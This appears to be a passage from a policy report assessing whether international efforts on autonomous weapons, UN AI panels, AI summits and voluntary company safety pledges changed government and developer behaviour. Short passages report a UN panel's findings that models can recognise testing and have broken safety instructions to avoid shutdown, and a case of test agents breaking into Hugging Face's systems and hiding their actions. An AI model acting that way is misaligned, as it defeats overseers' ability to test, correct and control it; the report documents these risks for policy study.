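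The Paris Call used those words a year later. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also tasked the EU's cybersecurity agency with helping governments with policies to sustain the general availability or integrity of the public core. Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the issue, also sat on the Global Commission. In 2021 the United Nations experts listed technical infrastructure "essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as an example of what may be critical infrastructure.

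A phrase this specific is good evidence of influence, because governments drafting on their own would be unlikely to choose the same words. But the UN experts adopted the idea in a weaker form. They left out the term "public core" and mentioned the infrastructure as an example under an existing norm, so that norm's limits apply to it too.

There is no comparable evidence about behaviour. In April 2019 Cisco researchers described a campaign, which they thought a state had sponsored, that hijacked domain name records to spy on at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. The victims included an organisation that runs one of the internet's root servers. The hackers did not break the domain name system for everyone, but a government would gain little by doing so, since its own economy uses the same internet.

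### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further decision by a person. Governments began discussing such weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). After three years of informal meetings, the treaty's expert group began formal work in 2017.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The first is that the law of war applies fully to these weapons. Another is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, since a machine cannot be held accountable. A third is that people should not think of the weapons as human. The principles contain no ban, and governments could comply without changing any weapon or purchase.

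The United States could easily accept the principles agreed in the UN talks on autonomous weapons because it already had a stricter policy. A 2012 Pentagon directive, issued two years before the talks began, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and sets out who must review a new weapon before the military develops it. American officials have long argued that existing law is enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Russia has also resisted new rules. Supporters of a treaty reply that a general duty to avoid harming civilians gives little guidance to an engineer deciding how far a drone may choose its own target.

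António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to agree on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. The talks' mandate expired that year. In September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' resistance had made agreement doubtful. The expert group adopted a weakened report that month.

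The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own mid-week count of support. The treaty has 128 parties, but they decide by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) tracks the changes to the text.

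| Stage | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, with prohibitions and restrictions |
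| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus; no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version, which gives states until 2028. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. The account is most specific about Russia, whose delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The text keeps all the main military powers in the talks but lets any of them stop the talks from producing a rule.

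States can sometimes reach agreement under the consensus rule. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. The United States had just dropped its own plans for such weapons, and no large industry or war effort depended on them. Governments that failed to get a full ban on landmines through the CCW in the 1990s wrote a separate treaty in Ottawa, and campaigners now want to do the same for autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the one on landmines.

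### What armed forces did meanwhile

Militaries show no sign of delaying purchases while diplomats negotiate. In 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which their makers had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether a drone had chosen a human target by itself.

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It delivered only hundreds on time, and press reports blamed unreliable equipment and slow production. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between pilots and drones, so engineers have added software that can follow a target over the last stretch of the flight after the link fails. In 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this type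 under a Pentagon contract. A person still picks the target in most such systems, and activists quoted by ABC News agree that armies have not yet widely deployed fully independent weapons.

That delay is the closest thing to restraint in the record, but technical limits explain it better than the talks do. Software still confuses targets, and commanders do not want weapons that might hit their own troops. Meanwhile, jamming has given both armies a strong reason to automate more of the attack. No government has publicly cancelled an autonomous weapon because of the Geneva talks.

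### The military AI summits

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). Companies and academics attend alongside governments, and the summits cover military uses of AI beyond weapons, such as intelligence analysis and planning. The texts are voluntary, and states decide whether to endorse them. Natorski, who attended some of these debates, finds the same pattern across AI diplomacy in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with many groups taking part but governments keeping control of the agenda and the final text.

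About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, neither of which goes much beyond what the Pentagon already requires of its own forces. The United States therefore probably refused more because of its attitude to international commitments in 2026 than because of what these principles required. Russia, which the hosts had not invited to The Hague, endorsed none of the three texts.

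## Have the UN's panels on AI influenced policy?

The UN has moved faster on civilian AI than on weapons. An advisory body reported to the Secretary-General in September 2024, and by July 2026 governments had set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, both of which had begun work. That is a good record of creating institutions, but their influence on national laws and AI companies is much harder to show, partly because the panel published its first report only in July 2026.

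### Seven recommendations

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 people from 33 countries to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to propose how the world should govern AI (UN, 2024). The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none.

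The body made seven recommendations. The table lists them alongside what governments later agreed, either in the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital policy from September 2024, or in General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

| Recommendation | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with yearly reports | Panel of 40 experts, with yearly reports and shorter briefs | Adopted |
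| Policy dialogue twice a year, where states could share AI incidents | Dialogue once a year, for up to two days | Adopted in a weaker form |
| Exchange for AI standards | A call on standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
| Network for training and shared computing power | General support for partnerships of this kind | Weakened |
| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options | Weakened |
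| Global framework for AI data | A working group on data governance in general | Weakened |
| Small AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for all digital matters, built from the technology envoy's staff | Replaced |

Governments accepted the proposals that cost little and were not binding. The fund would have needed money, but in the Compact, as quoted in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, governments only asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". Almost two years later, the scientific panel still described the fund as a proposal.

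The advisory body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, once on opportunities and once on risks, and thought it a suitable place for states to report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. Governments cut one of the two meetings. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the subjects they chose, which include trustworthy AI, human rights and open-source development but not AI incidents.

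The advisory body probably gave the idea of a scientific panel official backing and helped to settle its design, since the resolution kept both the yearly reports and the members' independence. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the body's recommendation, but the dates suggest a less direct link. The General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the body's final report came out, and a draft from that April already included both a panel and a dialogue. Any influence must have come earlier, through the body's interim report of December 2023 and its contacts with diplomats. The idea was also already in circulation. Natorski cites a 2023 survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions and notes that scholars had suggested copying the UN's climate panel.

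### Choosing the members

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote. It limits the panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain, so neither can take up autonomous weapons. Guterres then invited applications, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. He recommended 40 of them from all regions for three-year terms.

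The United States had let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the members. Its delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

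The American objection matters more than one country's objection usually would. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and most leading AI companies are American. The US government is best placed to make those companies act on the panel's findings, but it is also the government most opposed to the panel's existence. Two of the panel's 40 members are from the United States, but they serve as individuals.

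Governments had also argued about the panel's independence. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a researcher who had negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the dispute. Developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, yet four of its members work mainly for American ones. Diplomats could not agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution left them vague. At the appointment meeting, Britain urged the members to agree on their own procedures and publish them.

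The panel's funding raised the same concern. It came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic organisation. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the panel has close links to donors who also financed AI companies the panel has assessed. Such links don't show that anyone altered a finding, and the panel's main warnings are unwelcome to those companies. But a body with no power depends on its reputation, so even an apparent conflict can reduce its influence.

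### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report in three months, after meeting once in person and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in the report that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and there is no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control.

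Other findings concern who benefits from AI. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. More than 7,000 languages exist, but developers train and tune models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The panel declined to draw a conclusion about jobs. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

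The panel's central idea is the "evidence dilemma", which is that officials must either act now on thin evidence or wait and risk acting too late. The panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that the practical effects of most are not measured. It plans a separate brief on which ones work.

The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the report contains no demands that a government could accept or refuse. The panel comes closest to a recommendation when it calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion is reasonable, but a UN body may be inclined to favour a UN platform.

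*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the definition of AI in the panel's report, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio fears that lawmakers will copy the definition. The report does state that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, but lawmakers are most likely to borrow its definition.

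### The Hugging Face brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The panel published a brief on the case on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises a case that met all three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of AI: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The first lesson was that people had overlooked basic cyber security. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that uncertainty is not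 evidence that such systems will remain controllable.

The brief shows how fast this kind of panel can work. It came out while governments were still discussing the event, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. However, briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments also couldn't discuss the brief soon afterwards at the dialogue, which had met in July and will not meet again until May 2027. The twice-yearly schedule that the advisory body proposed would have helped.

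### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 people and 163 national delegations, with over 60 ministers. The larger figure may count registrations. On either count, most of the 118 countries absent from earlier initiatives must have sent someone.

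The scholars compared the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted governance based on human rights law. The statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. States often called for some coordination of rules but said little about where they would prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. They agreed most on access to AI technology and the skills to govern it.

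El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue and published their summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and closing them needs investment.
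- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

States could agree with these without changing any laws. The human rights point also covers a disagreement that was plain in the statements. Child protection is more specific, but others besides the UN were working on it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments against AI-generated child abuse material from another summit that summer, a French-led meeting of advanced economies.

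### Looking for changed laws and budgets

The panel's report came out five days before the dialogue opened. Most delegations had probably written their statements by then, so the dialogue is a poor test of whether governments use the panel's findings.

The panel did lead to some budget decisions. Its secretariat acknowledges that it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar fund. These payments and Spain's offer to host the panel's first in-person meeting show support for the institution, but they do not show that any ministry changed its own AI policy after reading the report.

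The UN has reused some of the advisory body's work. The panel's 2026 report repeats its count of 118 absent countries, crediting the UN's trade and development agency and describing the countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The original count covered seven initiatives up to 2024 and was already out of date by the time of the dialogue.

The panel has an even harder task influencing companies, because its job is to analyse existing research and it has no power to demand data. The advisory body had hoped that a panel would narrow the gap in knowledge between AI laboratories and everyone else, but the laboratories still decide what to publish. If OpenAI or a regulator now tightens the rules for testing agents, the break-in at Hugging Face would be enough to explain the change, so an evaluator would need a document citing the brief to credit the panel.

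### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already had a scientific report on AI before the UN panel existed. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned it, and 96 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition in January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* presents the report as preparation for the next summit, in Paris. A second edition followed in 2026.

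The best evidence of the International AI Safety Report's use in lawmaking is indirect and comes from California. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by the state's governor published a report on advanced AI that drew on the International AI Safety Report among many other sources. That September the governor signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the law's opening findings refer to the expert group. This is weak evidence that the International AI Safety Report led to the law, because in 2024, before its first full edition came out, the legislature had already passed a stricter AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

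Individual experts also carry influence from one body to another. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and now co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma. Governments would therefore have had many of the UN panel's safety warnings without it, from some of the same scientists. The UN panel adds wider subjects, such as languages and farming, and a mandate from the General Assembly. That may matter most to governments that did not help commission the earlier report.

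### Ozone and climate

Two older scientific bodies suggest what an expert panel can achieve.

| | Ozone assessments | Climate panel (IPCC) | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between reports | Four years at most | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, plus briefs |
| Do governments approve the wording? | No | Yes, for the summaries | No | No |
| Where governments take it up | Treaty with binding cuts and trade limits | Treaty under which each country sets its own target | AI summits | Global Dialogue |

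The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires experts to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Its parties have used these reviews to tighten the rules. The original text would have halved production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996. Such cuts bind all parties, even those that voted against them, and the treaty bans trade in the chemicals with countries outside it.

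In early March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), told American senators that the evidence did not justify giving them up. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over heavily populated latitudes, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company was developing substitutes and could expect to profit from them, so the report was not its only motive, but the report best explains the timing.

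Researchers disagree about what made the ozone treaty work. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of it, gives much of the credit to the technical panels, where engineers from industry worked out which uses could do without ozone-depleting chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett stresses the trade ban, which made staying outside the treaty costly. Downs and colleagues, as described earlier, doubt that the treaty required polluters to do much more than they were already prepared to do. On any of these accounts, the science mattered because substitutes were close at hand and governments had a treaty through which to act on it.

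The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988. Governments choose its questions and approve its summaries line by line, so they find it hard to reject the findings later. Approval has become harder as climate policy has become more divisive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The panel's reports have led some countries to change their laws. In October 2018 it published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Within days, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country's target was still adequate. The advisers recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019.

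Worldwide, however, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might be even higher without the IPCC, but its reports could not make up for the cost of replacing the fuels that whole economies run on. The climate treaty has no trade ban like the ozone treaty's, and each country sets its own target.

AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced systems. In other ways it is closer to climate. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but AI companies have no safer product to replace the models from which they expect to profit. The UN panel also lacks the IPCC's line-by-line government approval. This lets it write quickly and bluntly, but no government has endorsed its findings, so each can easily ignore them. The British example suggests that the panel would have most influence in countries with an official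 body that must respond to new evidence.

### What happens in 2027

The second dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they have a harder task than their predecessors, who only had to summarise the discussion. The new chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first chairs acknowledged that states still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

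The panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year, according to the UN (2026), so the agreed text will be a better test of the panel's influence than the Geneva meeting was. If the priorities include outside testing of AI systems, governments will have taken up one of the panel's less welcome findings, since many companies would rather control testing themselves. If the priorities cover only access to technology and training, they will repeat what most states already wanted in July 2026.

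## Have AI summits and voluntary pledges changed what AI developers do?

AI summits have changed what developers publish more than how they build and release models. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and six of them released their first in February 2025, the month the plans were due. By mid-2026, four leading companies had weakened their commitments to stop if a model became too dangerous, which were among the strictest promises. By then, the EU and California had passed laws requiring similar plans.

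### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused narrowly on the danger that the most advanced models would help people make weapons or attack computer systems, or would escape human control. Company heads, researchers and a few campaigners attended by invitation, but only governments signed the declaration. Later summits used the same format but covered different subjects.

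| Summit | What governments agreed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on severe risks by 28 countries and the EU; the International AI Safety Report | Leading developers would let governments test models before release |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Declaration by ten countries and the EU; plans for a network of safety institutes | 16 companies would publish safety frameworks |
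| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the United States or Britain | Money for a foundation supporting AI in the public interest |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits, by more than 80 countries | Developers would share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

The first AI summit focused only on safety. At the close of the second, the hosts described a focus on "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity" in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). *Switzerland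 to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) lists its themes as human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI.

The summits' subject changed for several reasons. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit and regarded safety rules as a threat to American companies. Most countries have no company at the frontier of AI and care more about getting access to the technology than about testing models they don't make. The series also has no permanent secretariat to hold a new host to the last host's agenda. The wider subject attracted more governments. China signed at Bletchley, was not among the countries whose leaders signed in Seoul (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and endorsed the New Delhi text. But little in the New Delhi commitments would slow developers down.

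### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover the most capable general-purpose models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Each company agreed to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with examples;
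- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model crossed one;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold;
- publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025.

The companies could withhold details that were dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive, and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The text sets no penalty for breaking the pledge and names nobody to check compliance.

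The new parts of the Seoul commitments were the thresholds, the published framework and the promise to stop. The companies also affirmed a list of practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and protecting model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. That list closely follows eight commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023, and nine of the 16 Seoul signatories were among those companies.

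### When the frameworks appeared

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and tracks who has published one. The table below combines two of its lists, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with dates from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) and the companies' own documents. An asterisk marks the four companies that signed after the summit.

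| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Magic* (July), Naver |
| February 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft only) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia* |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
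| None by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI*, MiniMax* |

Of the original 16 signatories, 13 had no framework when they signed. Seven of those published one by the end of February 2025, six of them in the final month. The deadline almost certainly explains the timing, because six companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document in the same few weeks by chance. xAI did not publish its final version until 20 August, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

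The deadline seems to have had little effect once it passed. METR listed the same twelve companies with published frameworks in March and December 2025, so no other signatory published one between those dates. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026.

The Seoul summit deserves less credit for the three earliest frameworks. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the summit, while Google DeepMind published its own only days before. The earlier Bletchley summit may have played some part, since the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for it.

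The strongest alternative explanation for the later frameworks is that companies expected a law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and experts spent the following months drafting a code that calls for such frameworks. The largest developers would probably have needed one by late 2025 even without the Seoul summit, so it may have led Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to publish theirs only months earlier. Cohere, G42 and Naver were smaller and faced less legal pressure, so the summit more plausibly influenced them. But Cohere's framework mostly covers risks to its business customers, with little on catastrophic risks.

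Comparing signatories with companies that stayed out does not show whether the Seoul pledge changed what companies do. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign and have no framework, but none of the three Chinese companies that signed has one either. Being Chinese predicts the absence of a framework better than not signing does. The ideas in the Seoul text did spread beyond the companies that signed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes Chinese industry commitments that use similar language.

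### How companies scored

Some companies published frameworks that left out part of what they had promised. In December 2025 METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, although all four companies had agreed at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

Four assessments have scored companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2023 pledges. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the Seoul signatories at the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered safety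 practices more broadly.

| Assessment | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, from their public documents up to the end of 2024 | Average 53%; from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| The Midas Project | 16 Seoul signatories, February 2025 | Ten missed part of the promise; six F grades; best grade B- (Anthropic) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%; from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
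| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies on 37 indicators, graded by seven experts, July 2026 | Best grade C+ (Anthropic); three F grades |

The percentages measure different things, so the fall from 53% to 18% does not mean companies got worse. Stelling and colleagues set a high standard and scored what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The median score for naming an executive responsible for risk was zero.

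Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into indicators such as "Insider threat detection program" and "Protect children". Two of them scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company scored zero on an indicator if they found no adequate public evidence, even if it had done the work privately. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The correct average must be closer to 17%, because none of the other five companies earned full marks, and even if each had earned two of the three points, the average would be only 21%.

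The same study gives good evidence of a selection effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments. Inflection's score supports this explanation. It signed with the first group but scored 37%, the same as Palantir and Stability AI in the second. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, which suggests that size and resources mattered more than the date of signing.

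None of the four assessments scored companies before they made their pledges, so none can measure how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's assessment has another problem, because it gives companies credit for signing the Seoul commitments and for answering the institute's own survey. Mistral, which signed at Seoul, still scored lower than DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

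Frameworks have sometimes changed how a model was released. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against biological and chemical weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy. This is better evidence that written thresholds influence developers than that the Seoul summit did, since Anthropic had its policy before the summit.

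### Weakening the promise to stop

The promise to stop developing a model was the most demanding in the Seoul text, because a company that stops falls behind its rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies now measure their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

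OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, and promised to say publicly if it did. It also removed persuasion from the risk categories the framework tracks.

Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and that drops the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities had been less conclusive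 than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act. In return, it promised regular public reports on risk.

The argument about rivals is serious. It matches the model by Downs and colleagues, in which countries keep a deep promise only if they expect others to respond to a breach. Here nobody could punish a rival that carried on. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and the Seoul text has no exception for competition. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost".

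By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but no company had offered to pause first. Both endorsements applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

### The safety institutes

Governments also used the summits to set up their own bodies for testing AI models. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan and Singapore had them by the Seoul summit, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. The institutes' staff test models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release.

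Developers were slow to give government AI safety institutes access to their models. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to give Britain's institute access before release, but three had not provided it by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access then improved. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the British and American institutes jointly tested models from both companies before release that year. By December 2025 the British institute reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

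Government testing of commercial models before release is one of the clearer changes in conduct linked to the summits, because it had scarcely existed before them. Britain had set up a task force on advanced AI months before the Bletchley summit, so it might have sought access anyway, but the summit gave it a public promise it could cite. Access is still voluntary, and companies choose which models to submit and how long the testers get.

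Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and narrowed its work to crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. That June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks include testing foreign models and opposing what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation. The technical work changed less than the names, as both bodies still test whether models can help with cyber attacks and biological weapons.

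The Commerce Department, which houses the American centre, can also issue binding orders. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, it ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Later that summer it placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. No summit pledge is known to have stopped a release that quickly.

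### A definition that became law

Voluntary texts can also influence companies when lawmakers use their wording in legislation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles on AI in May 2019. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society prepared them, but governments made the final decision. The principles defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives.

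In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a definition of AI for the EU's AI Act. It borrowed the OECD's phrases about human-defined objectives and influencing environments, but tied them to a list of programming techniques. Critics said the list would cover ordinary software and go out of date. In November 2023, while EU legislators were negotiating the Act, the OECD revised its own definition to include systems whose objectives people have not spelled out. The final Act, adopted in 2024, dropped the list and used the OECD's new wording. Both texts describe a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

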